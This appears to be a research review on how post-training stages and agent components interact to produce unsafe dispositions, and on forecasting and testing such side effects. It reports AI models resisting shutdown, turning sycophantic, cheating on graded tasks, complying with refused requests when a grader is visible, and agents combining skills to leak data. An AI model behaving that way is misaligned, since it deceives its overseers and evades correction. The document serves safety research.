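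The behaviour also has to be far from any threshold. Suppose a model gives misaligned answers 0.01% of the time, and two components each add 4 to the log-odds. Either one alone raises the rate to 0.5%, but both together raise it to 23%. Adding the two effects in log-odds predicts this correctly, but only if the reviewer has measured the starting rate, which takes tens of thousands of test answers. Working in log-odds also can't predict a real switch in behaviour, such as the one between hints that were right 25% of the time and hints that were right half the time.

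Full training stages often violate these conditions. The closest four-way comparisons in real language models are one on Olmo 3's preference data and one on distillation. Adding the separate effects would have overestimated the rise in sycophancy by about 15 percentage points in the first and the gain in accuracy by about 4.5 points in the second. Adding would be more dangerous in cases like the hints, where the separate effects are close to zero and their sum predicts no problem.

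Adding up the separate effects of two training stages is a reasonable way to predict their combined effect when both are short, low-learning-rate adjustments to unrelated behaviours, but it is a poor basis for approving a new reward for a model that has just been trained on a new dataset.

### Proofs that safe parts can make an unsafe whole

In 2026, two papers proved that safety isn't compositional for systems of AI agents. In *Safety is Non-Compositional*, Spera represents an agent as a set of capabilities and rules by which some capabilities produce others. A set is safe if applying the rules repeatedly never produces a forbidden capability.

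The proof needs only three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and a forbidden one, f, and one rule:

u₁ and u₂ together produce f

Neither an agent with only u₁ nor an agent with only u₂ can reach f, but they can if they combine their capabilities. For example, u₁ might be reading a company's customer records, u₂ sending email to outsiders, and f leaking the records. This couldn't happen if every rule required only one capability, because everything the pair could reach would be reachable by one of them alone.

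Spera acknowledges that the mathematics isn't new and that security researchers have studied similar combinations of privileges for decades. He argues that it matters for modern AI systems because their tools often depend on each other. In two public datasets of agents using several tools, 42.6% of the records contained a step that needed more than one capability at once. Most such steps are harmless, such as booking a flight, which requires both a price and a visa check, so this isn't an estimate of how many systems are unsafe. Spera works for a company that builds AI systems of this kind, and a provisional patent covers his methods.

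Franco and Gershenson prove a similar result with agents that exchange messages. Agent αₖ sends the number k and stops. Agent βₖ runs a dangerous program if it receives k and otherwise does nothing. Each agent is safe alone, and a pair is dangerous only when the numbers match.

They also prove that no list of approved agents can identify exactly the safe pairs. α₁ is safe with β₂, and α₂ is safe with β₁, so all four must be on the list. But α₁ and β₁ are then both on the list, even though they are dangerous together.

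Spera's conclusion that better component design can't repair this kind of failure is too strong. If a reviewer rejected every component with u₁, all combinations of the remaining components would be safe. Likewise, an approved list with no β agents would never contain a dangerous pair. These strict rules are compositional, but they also reject many harmless combinations. The proofs rule out only a check of separate components that approves all the safe combinations and none of the unsafe ones.

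*When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) looks for such combinations in practice. Skills are add-ons, often written by volunteers, that give an AI agent new abilities. Of 1,520 skills from the ClawHub registry, 651 passed individual inspection, which makes 211,575 possible pairs. An automatic scanner flagged 22.25% of these pairs. From human review of a sample, the paper estimates that 18.2% of the flagged pairs were real risks, or about 14,000 in this registry, and the rest were false alarms. Inspecting skills one at a time would have missed all of the real risks.

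In the same paper, the requests stayed fixed and only the installed skills changed. The model complied most often when it had no skills. Skills determine what an agent can do, but whether the agent does it still depends on the model.

All three papers concern capabilities that people combine at run time, not during training. Installing one tool doesn't change another, and in Spera's framework a capability remains available once an agent has it. But training stages all change the same weights, so a later stage can erase what the model learned in an earlier one, and the order of the stages matters.

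Removing a component from post-training can make a model dangerous, so one of Spera's theorems fails for training. In his framework, every subset of a safe set is safe. But removing the 50 safety examples from the repaired version of s1.1's reasoning data would bring back the loss of refusals. So a reviewer of training recipes has to check deletions as carefully as additions.

The logical point does carry over to training. One counterexample is enough to disprove the general rule that safe parts make a safe whole, and the hint experiment is one. The reward and the hints correspond to u₁ and u₂, and following wrong hints corresponds to f. We can't tell from the proofs or the experiment how often real training recipes fail this way.

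### Whether better component review would have been enough

One could argue that most of the known failures happened because single components were reviewed badly. Component review can mean reading the data and reward rules, or training a model with that component alone and testing it. The two methods would have caught different failures.

| Case | Reading the component | Training with it alone |
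|---|---|---|
| Warm rewrites of ChatGPT answers | Unlikely to reveal it | Reveals it |
| Reward for brevity | Might reveal it | Reveals it |
| Reasoning data that weakened refusals | Would not reveal it | Reveals it if the starting model refuses reliably |
| GPT-4o's thumbs signal | Might raise suspicion | Reveals it only if the signal was enough by itself |
| Reward for the Nerdy personality | Unlikely to reveal it | Reveals the creature words, but not their spread to the next model |
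| Correct-answer reward with users' hints | Would not reveal it | Would not reveal it |

This largely supports the argument. Several failures that people describe as interactions would have shown up in a short training run with the right test. OpenAI's launch process had no such test for the GPT-4o changes.

But the table was easy to fill in because the failures are already known. Before the goblins appeared, nobody had a reason to test whether a reward for playfulness favored creature words. The known cases are probably also biased toward faults in a single component, which are easier to trace than faults that need two. And no test of the reward alone would have predicted what happened with the hints.

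### Whether only the finished model matters

Another response is to ignore the components and test only the finished model. Users interact with that model, and testing it requires no rule about how the components' effects combine. Testing the finished model is also the only approach that could catch all the cases in the table.

The GPT-4o update shows that testing the combined model is not enough on its own. The model passed OpenAI's offline evaluations and A/B tests. Such tests, like tests of a single component, can miss a disposition if nobody measures the right behaviour or if the behaviour appears only in unusual contexts.

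Knowing the components helps testers decide what to test. Models trained on insecure code passed the standard questions after benign training but still misbehaved when the prompt resembled the code examples. A tester who had seen the training data would know to try that format, but would have to guess it with access only to the finished model.

Approval should depend on tests of the finished model, but reviewing the components can still be useful, partly because late tests leave fewer options. By the time OpenAI's staff noticed the creature words in GPT-5.5, the habit was already in the weights.

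### Judging a stage by what it hands on

As a third approach, Acikgoz and colleagues propose that developers judge a stage by both the capability it adds and the state it leaves for the next stage, which they call its learning interface. A stage can improve the current model but make the next stage less effective, as RLVR did when distillation came next.

Some measurements of that state help in choosing a teacher. Before distillation, Acikgoz and colleagues calculated the share of the student's own tokens that the teacher's signal would make more likely. Choosing the teacher with the highest share gave the best result for two of three students. KL divergence was a worse guide, because the teacher closest to each of the two smaller students by that measure produced the lowest accuracy.

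Among distilled checkpoints, accuracy before RLVR predicted which one would do best afterward. The most accurate checkpoint, from step 50, finished at 43.1%, while later checkpoints, which had already declined, finished at 38.5 to 40.8%. But as the comparison with SFT showed, accuracy couldn't predict which kind of preparation would benefit more from RLVR, so a measurement that works within one training method may fail between methods.

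This approach amounts to assume-guarantee reasoning with an incomplete P, so it can't guarantee anything about the final model, but it can still catch errors. A team that measured agreement before the preference stage would see that fine-tuning had raised it from 1% to 20%, and that its earlier test of the preference data no longer applied. In the goblin case, the handover included training examples as well as a checkpoint, and checking word frequencies in those examples could have found the creature words before GPT-5.5 learned them.

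Reviewing components separately would help less with GPT-4o if several reward signals interacted within a single stage, because no handover would separate them. No handover separates the hints from the reward for correct answers either. Reviewers would have to treat everything within such a stage as one component.

The evidence for this approach also comes from mathematics and science scores in small models. For sycophancy, the nearest equivalent is the covariance between agreement and reward across the incoming checkpoint's responses, but this leaves out generalisation between prompts. A direct test would put several equally sycophantic checkpoints with different training histories through the same preference stage. If they ended up equally sycophantic, a simple measurement of sycophancy at the handover might be enough. If they didn't, researchers could look for a measurement that predicts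 the difference.

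## Predicting side effects by reading a training recipe

Someone has to train a checkpoint before it can be measured at a handover. Predicting side effects from the data alone would take less compute, and nobody would have to create a misaligned model to discover them. Researchers have asked people and language models to make such predictions, and have tried making them from a model's internal activity. Nearly all of these tests involve one dataset and one round of supervised fine-tuning.

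Small details of the training data can determine the side effects. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that insecure code did not cause emergent misalignment in the original experiment when the examples framed it as educational. A reviewer who checked the code only for security flaws would not expect the framing to matter.

### How well researchers predict side effects

Earlier papers had found only a few dozen datasets with surprising side effects, too few to test predictions on. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) therefore built thousands in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*. They wanted each dataset to make a particular behaviour more common, look like ordinary post-training data, and give a reader no reason to expect the behaviour.

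One of their four methods imitates evolution. A language model writes short descriptions of possible datasets, then turns each description into about 150 prompts and responses. The researchers fine-tune a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on each dataset and score the results. They keep the best descriptions, a language model makes small edits to them, and the cycle repeats. Another method uses reinforcement learning to train a generator that rewrites real SFT examples. The generator gets more reward when training on its examples increases the likelihood of answers that show the behaviour, relative to neutral answers. The other two methods come from research on subliminal learning and either rewrite or filter existing datasets.

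A search like this can exploit flaws in the model that judges it, just as reinforcement learning can exploit a reward model. Ye and colleagues therefore rescored the finished datasets with stronger judges that the search had never used. Of 9,119 candidates, 6,575 still made the target behaviour more common, and these form the DSSE-1 collection.

To measure naturalness, a judge model compares two datasets and picks the one that looks more like real post-training data. A Bradley–Terry model turns these choices into ratings. To measure surprisingness, three versions of GPT-5.6 each read a dataset and pick which of eight behaviours it causes. The score is the share that pick wrongly. All three picked wrongly for 20% of the datasets in the collection. In a harder version, Claude Opus 4.8 lists four possible side effects without seeing the options.

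The eight behaviours are encouraging self-harm, encouraging drunk driving, threatening the user, resisting shutdown, speaking as if from the nineteenth century, losing composure under criticism, favouring academic careers, and siding with a superior civilisation against humanity. One dataset includes answers to questions about how to thicken a stew, how to fix a printer and who designed the Hagia Sophia. After training on it, the small Qwen model showed some sign of encouraging self-harm in 5 of 80 test responses.

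Ye and colleagues then asked machine learning researchers to read datasets from the collection and choose which of the eight behaviours each one caused. The 21 who passed an attention check were right 63% of the time. Random guessing would have scored 50%, because most datasets cause several behaviours and any of them counted as correct. When the only correct answer was the behaviour the dataset was built to cause, the researchers scored 21%, compared with 12.5% for random guessing.

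Even the 63% is lower than the 67% someone would have scored by predicting every time that the model would become more likely to resist shutdown, since 43 of the 64 datasets in the study had that effect.

Participants spent a median of 2.6 minutes on each dataset, and the sample deliberately included hard cases, so the study doesn't show how well a careful reviewer would do on ordinary data. Participants scored 24 points above chance on datasets that all three GPT models had identified, but only 5 points above chance on datasets that none of the models had identified.

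Some of the side effects are also unstable, which limits how accurate any prediction can be. Ye and colleagues took 540 datasets from an extended version of the collection, all of which had met the stricter standard for causing their target behaviour, and fine-tuned the same small model on them again. Only 66% met the standard the second time. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) trained each model on insecure code with two random seeds, and needed a separate category for misalignment that appeared with only one seed.

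### Language models as forecasters

GPT-5.6 Sol, the most expensive of the three GPT models, was right in 86% of trials on the datasets from the human study and named the target behaviour in 57%. Most of its other correct answers were "resisting shutdown", so the 86% partly reflects how common that side effect is. It was still much better than the researchers at finding the target.

GPT-5.6 Sol did no better than chance in another test, from *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026). It had to predict whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would increase a given failure mode, such as deception or sycophancy. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.8% on a version where half the correct answers were yes.

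The two results are compatible because the questions differ. Every dataset in DSSE-1 has some effect, so the forecaster only has to identify it. Chen and colleagues name the failure mode and ask whether it will increase, and in their original test set the answer was no about 78% of the time. Their question is closer to the one a reviewer of real training data faces.

The benchmark has over 5,000 questions, covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes. The correct answer to a question is yes if the failure mode increases by a statistically significant amount and by more than harmless fine-tuning usually changes it in that model. The second condition matters because harmless data also changes dispositions. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that training on data with no intended preference still changed how often models named particular animals,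 in no consistent direction. The frequencies fluctuated most for the animals that models named most often before training.

Chen and colleagues measure accuracy mainly by AUROC, the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a random case where the failure mode increased than to a random case where it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5. Frontier models that only read the question and 100 training examples scored between 0.48 and 0.65. Models asked to predict the effects of their own fine-tuning scored 0.448.

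A system that breaks the problem into parts reached 0.801. An AI agent first searches the dataset and reports any corrupting patterns. Another model uses the report to score how coherently the data pushes towards each failure mode. A logistic regression then combines four inputs: the score for the failure mode in question, the highest score across all failure modes, how often the failure mode increased in other training runs, and how often the model showed it before training. Chen and colleagues tested the system on stronger models than those it had learned from, and on new datasets.

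The agent's report gives two scores, and the regression relies almost entirely on the general one. The system therefore seems better at recognising data that will cause problems than at predicting which ones.

The test also depends on multiple-choice questions. When Chen and colleagues used the system's scores to remove examples from UltraChat, an ordinary chat dataset, models trained on the remaining data usually gave fewer misaligned answers to such questions. In longer conversations with GPT-4.1, the benefit was too small to distinguish from noise.

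### Simulating a dataset's effect without training

Another approach uses the model's response to the data. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, who are not the OpenAI team behind the "toxic persona" feature, start by running the model on every training example without changing its weights. They record the internal activity at the last token of each example and average it over the dataset:

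h = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_n) / n

They then ask the same model test questions, such as "What is your favourite animal?", and add a multiple of this average to its activity, a, as it answers:

new activity = a + αh

They do this in every layer, with a separate average for each. The prediction is the rate at which the model now shows the behaviour. If it starts naming pandas more often, they predict that fine-tuning on the data will have the same effect.

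Wang and colleagues tested the method on data that carried hidden preferences, after people and language models had removed anything visibly related to them. For Qwen2.5-32B, the method predicted that the model would prefer pandas 23.2% of the time, and the actual rate after training was 63.4%. A keyword search and a check by GPT-4o found no sign of this preference. The table shows the results for a smaller model, Qwen3-14B.

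| Hidden preference | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The method predicted the right direction for three of the four preferences, but greatly underestimated the change for Reagan. It predicted that the preference for New York would rise, but that preference almost disappeared. The method is more useful for warning that a dataset may carry a hidden preference than for estimating how strong the preference will become.

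Choosing α is another problem. With four training examples from the Reagan data, the predicted rate was 15.6% at α = 1, 17.6% at α = 2 and zero at α = 3, where the model's output became nonsense. Wang and colleagues tried values from 0 to 8 and reported the best result. A developer who hadn't trained the model would have to choose α some other way.

The method takes fairly little compute. Predicting the panda preference in Qwen3-14B took 449 seconds of GPU time, compared with 2,519 for fine-tuning. But it needs access to the model's internals, so outside reviewers couldn't use it on most commercial models.

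### Persona vectors and value representations

A reviewer who knows which disposition to look for can measure it more directly with a persona vector, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. To compute one, researchers collect responses that show a trait and responses that show its opposite, then subtract the model's average internal activity on the second set from its average on the first. The difference is a direction in the model's activity. Adding it to that activity makes the model show the trait more strongly, and training data that produces activity in this direction may strengthen the trait.

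Persona vectors seem to last through training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that vectors taken from early in the pretraining of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model still steered the finished assistant, so a reviewer might be able to use the same vector at every stage of a recipe. But the reviewer couldn't tell from the vector's stability how far the next stage will move the model along it.

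Some traits are easier to detect than others. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) reports that an impoliteness vector separated contemptuous responses from others with an AUROC of 0.98. A sycophancy vector scored only 0.57 at separating responses that mainly pushed back against the user from those that didn't push back at all. These tests measured text that models had already written, so they don't directly show how well the vectors predict the effects of training, but they suggest that a sycophancy vector could miss a lot.

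In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), a different team from both earlier Liu groups, tested whether such vectors can predict how training on one value affects others. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave, and trained four base models on 49 of them, one value at a time, with DPO and separately with SFT. They then tested each model on scenarios where two values conflict.

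A score measures how training a model on one value affects how often it follows a second. When the rate rises, the score is the rise divided by the largest rise possible. If the original model follows the second value in 60% of scenarios and the trained model follows it in 80%, the rate has risen by 20 of a possible 40 points, so the score is 0.5. When the rate falls, the score is the fall divided by the starting rate, with a minus sign.

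Liu and colleagues compared these scores with the similarity between the two values' representations. Similarity between written descriptions of the values had a rank correlation of only 0.05 with the training effects. The best methods based on internal activity, including persona vectors, reached 0.45. Any such measure could have reached at most about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions, while training on value A can change value B more than training on B changes A.

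The gap between 0.05 and 0.45 is a good reason not to rely on the names of values, since two values that sound unrelated may be closely linked inside a model. Still, a correlation of 0.45 leaves most of the variation unexplained, so such predictions could help a developer decide which side effects to test for first but couldn't replace the tests.

A model's internal activity may also help predict where misalignment will appear. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity on test questions before narrow fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers to those questions would be afterwards.

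### What these methods say about combinations

In their benchmark, Chen and colleagues test a simple kind of combination by mixing examples of bad behaviour into two real post-training datasets, at 10%, 25% and 50% of the total. As the share of sycophantic examples in UltraChat rose, the system's accuracy stayed about the same. This is evidence that the system can handle dilution within one stage, but the experiment doesn't test whether two datasets that are acceptable on their own are harmful together.

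Wang and colleagues' experiments used datasets made up entirely of examples with a hidden preference, and they left mixtures for future work. Their formula shows what to expect. If a share p of the examples comes from dataset A and the rest from B, the average activity is

h = p · h_A + (1 − p) · h_B

The two datasets' separate averages determine their combined average. The method could still predict an interaction, because a model's behaviour doesn't change in proportion to the activity added. But it can't capture how training on one dataset changes what the model learns from the other. It would also predict that the order of two SFT stages makes no difference, because the average is the same whichever dataset comes first.

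Liu and colleagues did train models on combinations of values. They built 64 random sets of six values and trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on each. They predicted that models trained on more similar values would follow them more reliably after an inserted message in the conversation contradicted those values. The average similarity between a set's persona vectors had a correlation of 0.43 with this robustness. When similarity was measured from written descriptions instead, the correlation was 0.12 and not statistically significant.

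This prediction about a combination comes from measurements of its parts, but it covers how firmly a model keeps the values that its developers chose. Developers also need to know whether the combination will produce a disposition that nobody chose. The 64 models could also help answer that question if someone compared their effects on other values with the sums of the single-value effects.

The most explicit model of interactions between datasets comes from pretraining. Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy*, analysed 52 open models whose pretraining mixtures are public, dividing the data into eight domains, such as code, mathematics and books. Scaling laws normally predict a model's performance from its size and the total amount of data, D. Hamidieh and colleagues also estimate how much each domain helps on each benchmark, and replace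 D with an effective amount that depends on pairs of domains:

log D_eff = log D + Σ (γ_k + γ_m) σ_km s_km

The sum covers every pair of domains, k and m. γ_k measures how much domain k helps on the benchmark, and σ_km measures how strongly the two domains interact. s_km is close to the logarithm of the number of tokens in the smaller domain, and is zero if either domain is missing. When the product is positive, the model performs as if it had trained on more data than it did.

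The largest interactions were between code and science and between code and mathematics. The estimates come from existing models, so Hamidieh and colleagues describe them as associations. They then trained new models on the mixtures their method predicted would be best and worst, and the results matched the predicted ranking.

All 11 benchmarks in the study measure capabilities such as coding, mathematics and predicting text. *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?* (Zeng, Hui and colleagues, 2025) also deals with task performance, and neither study predicts dispositions.

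Adapting the formula to dispositions would be difficult. It would require many models with known training mixtures, all given the same tests, and few developers publish full post-training recipes. The formula also covers only pairs, while a recipe with ten components has 45 pairs and 968 larger combinations. In the formula, the interaction grows smoothly as the smaller domain grows, so it would fit poorly where a disposition appears abruptly, as hint-following did.

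### From one dataset to a whole recipe

Some evidence suggests that a prediction about a dataset will hold for different starting models. Ye and colleagues tried the DSSE-1 datasets on five other models from two model families, and 72% of the datasets had their side effect in all five. Chen and colleagues found that the choice of dataset explained more of the variation in their results than the choice of model. If the same is true of checkpoints within a recipe, a warning about a dataset would still be worth taking seriously after someone changes an earlier stage.

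But surprising side effects, which reviewers most need help with, carry over less well to other models. Side effects that all three GPT models had identified appeared in all five other models 84% of the time, compared with 53% for those that none had identified. The starting model's alignment can matter too. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found that models that started out better aligned tended to deteriorate more when trained on insecure code, with a correlation of −0.60. This compares different models, but if the same is true of checkpoints of a single model, a successful safety stage could increase the damage from a later dataset.

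Errors also add up over a recipe. Chen and colleagues' system is right about 70% of the time when half the answers are yes. Suppose it is equally accurate on harmful and harmless cases, and 22% of cases are harmful, as in their test set. A dataset that the system clears would still have an 11% chance of increasing the failure mode. If the system cleared eight datasets and its errors were independent, there would be a 60% chance that at least one of them was harmful by itself. Harmful cases are probably much rarer in practice, because the benchmark contains a lot of deliberately bad data. If only 2% of cases were harmful, the chance for eight datasets would fall to about 7%, but over 95% of the system's warnings would be false alarms.

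A forecaster could correctly predict the effect of each dataset alone and still not know the effect of training on both in sequence. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code and then on benign chat. A forecaster who considered each dataset separately would correctly predict misalignment from the first and none from the second, but would miss the conditional misalignment that remained after both. Predicting that result would require working out how benign chat affects a model already trained on insecure code.

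The side effects of reinforcement learning are even harder to predict, because a reviewer can read the prompts and the reward beforehand but not the responses that the model will train on. The reviewer could sample responses from the checkpoint where training starts, but the model's responses change as training continues.

Extending a benchmark like *Alignment Forecasting* to pairs of datasets would directly test whether forecasters can predict a combined effect better than by adding up the separate effects. Training every model on every dataset separately takes at most 544 runs, while training every model on every pair in both orders would take 16,864. A random sample of 50 pairs, trained in both orders on one small model, would be enough for this test and would need only 100 two-stage runs.

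## Testing a combined recipe and deciding whether to approve it

Forecasts can help a developer decide what to test first, but the developer still has to train models with a combination of changes to find out what it does. Eight proposed changes to a recipe form 28 pairs and 2⁸ = 256 combinations, including the old recipe with none of the changes and the new one with all eight. Post-training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took about 9 days, so training all 256 versions one after another on the same hardware would take over six years. If the changes are whole stages, most combinations can also run in more than one order.

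### Adding or removing one change

A developer can add each change to the old recipe on its own, which measures its effect without the others, or remove each change from the new recipe (an ablation), which measures its effect when all the others are present. Each method can miss a problem that the other finds, as these invented rates of sycophancy illustrate.

| Pattern | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Adding A | Removing A |
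|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either change is enough | 10% | 30% | 30% | 30% | +20 | 0 |
| Both changes are necessary | 10% | 10% | 10% | 30% | 0 | −20 |

Doing both takes 16 extra runs for eight changes. The difference between a change's effect in the new recipe and its effect in the old one equals the sum of all the interactions that involve that change. We can tell from a large difference that the change interacts with at least one other, but not which. A difference near zero is only mildly reassuring, because positive and negative interactions can cancel.

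Single-change tests are more useful when testers measure many behaviours in each model. The LessWrong post *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover. (imperfectly but significantly better than chance)* (megasilverfist, 2026) describes fine-tuning models to show more or less of each of 24 propensities, then measuring all 24 in each model, which gives 1,152 effects from 48 kinds of training. Forecasts recorded before the results came out had rank correlations of at most 0.36 with the measured effects, so measurement was still necessary.

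### Factorial designs

A factorial design varies several changes at once. If the eight changes are labelled A to H, a standard 16-run design uses every combination of A, B, C and D and sets the other four by rules. A run includes E if it includes one or all three of B, C and D. The same rule sets F from A, C and D; G from A, B and C; and H from A, B and D. One run is then the old recipe, one is the complete new recipe, and each of the other 14 contains exactly four changes.

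Each change appears in eight runs, so its main effect is the average of those eight minus the average of the other eight. Pairwise interactions cancel out of this comparison, but three-way interactions don't. The 28 pairs of changes fall into seven groups of four, and the runs give only a total for each group. For example, the pair AB is grouped with CG, DH and EF. If A were a reward based on users' ratings and B a memory feature, a worrying result for their group could come from the interaction between them or from one of the other three pairs.

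A developer can separately estimate all 28 pairwise interactions among eight changes in 64 runs by varying six of the changes freely and setting the other two by rules. This assumes that interactions among three or more changes are negligible.

| Test | Trained models | Time at 9 days each | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every checkpoint of the new recipe | 1 | 9 days | Each stage's effect after the stages before it |
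| Adding one change | 9 | 81 days | Each change's effect in the old recipe |
| Removing one change | 9 | 81 days | Each change's effect in the new recipe |
| 16-run factorial | 16 | 144 days | Main effects, separate from pairwise interactions |
| 64-run factorial | 64 | 576 days | Main effects and every pairwise interaction |
| Full factorial | 256 | 2,304 days | Every interaction |

Whether higher-order interactions are negligible depends on the scale used to measure them. In the earlier example with three added reward signals, the sycophancy rate was 40.5% with all three. Adding up the single effects and pairwise interactions in percentage points would predict only 22%, because the three-way interaction is 19 points. In log-odds, there is no interaction. A developer should therefore analyse the runs in log-odds as well, and always include a run of the exact recipe that may ship.

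Some factorial experiments need no retraining. *CO-GRAFT* (Selvendran, 2026) split each task between two versions of a search agent, one from before reinforcement learning and one from after. It assigned each of four roles, such as writing search queries or extracting the final answer, to one version or the other, which made 16 combinations. Query writing never accounted for more than 15% of the gain from training. This method shows which parts of the agent's behaviour improved and how they depend on each other, but not which data or reward improved them.

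### Random variation and small-scale runs

Two runs of the same recipe with different random seeds can produce different dispositions. Suppose the sycophancy rate has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points across such runs. An ablation that compares two single runs then has a 95% margin of error of about 8.3 points. In the 16-run factorial, the margin for a main effect is about 2.9 points, because each estimate uses all 16 models. Ablations would need eight copies of each of the nine models, or 72 runs, to match that precision. A two-by-two comparison that isolates the interaction of one pair, with a single run per cell, has a margin of nearly 12 points, so it would miss most interactions of a realistic size.

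Few developers can afford even 16 full-scale runs, so they use smaller models or shorter runs as proxies. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it trained at a smaller scale to assess the model's behaviour, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

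A proxy can show a problem that the full-scale run wouldn't have, or miss one that it would. A small model that can't do arithmetic may copy users' hints when a larger one would work out the answer, and a short run can stop before a rare high-scoring response becomes the usual one. Proxies are therefore better for choosing which combinations to test at full scale than for approving them. An interaction that has the same sign at two model sizes is more likely to appear at a third, but a team would still need to test the final model.

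### Testing each stage of Olmo 3.1

Testing every checkpoint takes no additional training and can reveal changes that don't show up in the finished model's scores. Dai and Patel (2026) did this in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* with the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1, whose developers released checkpoints from the end of each stage (SFT, DPO and RLVR).

They began each prompt with examples of an assistant complying with requests, then asked for something harmful. Each prompt contained 8, 16 or 32 examples of compliance with harmful requests and a varying number of examples of help with ordinary ones. They tested 1,404 harmful requests, each with two random selections of examples, and used another model to judge whether each answer was a refusal.

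If the model learns from the examples only that assistants comply, the ordinary ones should weaken its refusals too. Dai and Patel estimated this with

log-odds of compliance = b₀ + b₁ log(N_h + 1) + b₂ log(N_b + 1)

where N_h is the number of harmful examples and N_b the number of benign ones. After SFT, b₂ was 0.092. Going from no benign examples to 31 would therefore multiply the odds of compliance by about 1.4, which would raise a rate of 50% to about 58%. After DPO, b₂ was −0.011, and after RLVR it was −0.012, neither of them distinguishable from zero.

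So the weakness that SFT had left disappeared after DPO. A test with harmful requests alone wouldn't have measured this interaction between the training stage and the content of the prompt. But we can't tell from this comparison whether the preference data or the DPO method was responsible, or whether DPO would have worked the same way after different SFT. The comparison also covers only one model family. In other finished models, benign examples reduced harmful compliance for Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 and slightly increased it for GPT-OSS.

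DPO also more than doubled sycophantic switching in the smaller 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. The models and recipes aren't identical, but the contrast is a good reason not to judge a stage by its effect on one disposition. A team that tested only sycophancy might want to remove preference optimisation, even though refusal tests alone might suggest that this stage made the model safe.

An early checkpoint can also help predict later ones. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that behaviour after SFT is informative about the finished model, but that reinforcement learning can change how common a behaviour is dramatically. It therefore multiplies a behaviour's frequency, π, by its average advantage under the reward, Ā, as Geodesic's toy model does:

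Δθ = κη · π · Ā

Here, Δθ is the change per batch, and κη is a constant that depends on the recipe. A behaviour that appears in 20% of responses with an advantage of 0.1 would grow two and a half times as fast as one that appears in 1% with an advantage of 0.8. The Beam team fitted the constant to a single run and compared the forecasts of reward gains with 318 post-training runs. With measurements from before reinforcement learning, the equation also predicted whether a misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different reward functions. A tester can therefore measure a behaviour's frequency and advantage at the handover, but only if someone has named the behaviour.

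### Behaviours nobody thought to measure

However well an experiment is designed, it can't detect a behaviour that its tests don't cover. OpenAI added sycophancy evaluations only after the GPT-4o update had failed. In its assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic writes that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment as severe as that seen in the incidents. It has since added tests that target the behaviour directly, including a hacking exercise that can't be solved within the permitted scope.

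The context of a test can matter as much as its subject. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude Opus on the worst reinforcement learning environments they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The model cheated on graded tasks, but on alignment tests without hacking or grading it was no worse than the ordinary version and would refuse, for example, to help with a terrorist plot. When the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader visible, they could get it to do things it otherwise refused. An ablation that removed those environments from training would have shown almost no effect on the tests without hacking or grading.

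Open-ended audits, in which another model invents scenarios and looks for bad behaviour, can find some problems that fixed tests miss. Developers should also keep the models from their factorial runs and ablations so they can run new tests on all of them later without retraining.

### Attributing a disposition to a training pressure

Checkpoint tests show when a disposition changed, but not which of that stage's rewards or prompts caused the change. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) addresses this problem with Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The researchers report verifying the framework empirically on several models and reinforcement learning pipelines.

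They want measurements that can settle arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative. One example is Redwood Research's behavioural selection model. According to this model, training favours a pattern of thinking to the extent that the pattern leads to behaviour that gets it selected, and the AI's prior tendencies also affect which patterns are selected. Two people can accept this and still disagree about whether a particular reward will make an AI deceptive.

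A decomposition can assign each pressure a share of an observed change, much as the Price equation can be used to monitor selection during a run, but it does not predict what would have happened without that pressure. In the experiment with users' hints, dividing the change by reward signal would attribute all of the selection for hint-following to the reward for correct answers, although removing the hints would have prevented the problem just as well. In a run with several rewards, removing one also changes the responses that the others act on, so their shares would change too.

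Attribution still helps developers choose which ablations to run. If one of ten rewards accounts for most of the selection towards sycophancy, a developer with compute for only one extra run should use it to train without that reward.

### When AI systems write the changes

AI systems can now propose changes to a recipe much faster than people can test the combinations. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) introduced an agent that designs fine-tuning to correct safety failures with minimal human help. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, tried this on a larger scale.

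In one experiment, teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on one alignment failure at a time, such as sycophancy, deception or reward hacking, in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and received scores on several safety benchmarks. A team could continue for up to 48 hours. The agents produced 1,601 methods in all. For each of the ten failures, the best method also improved scores on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

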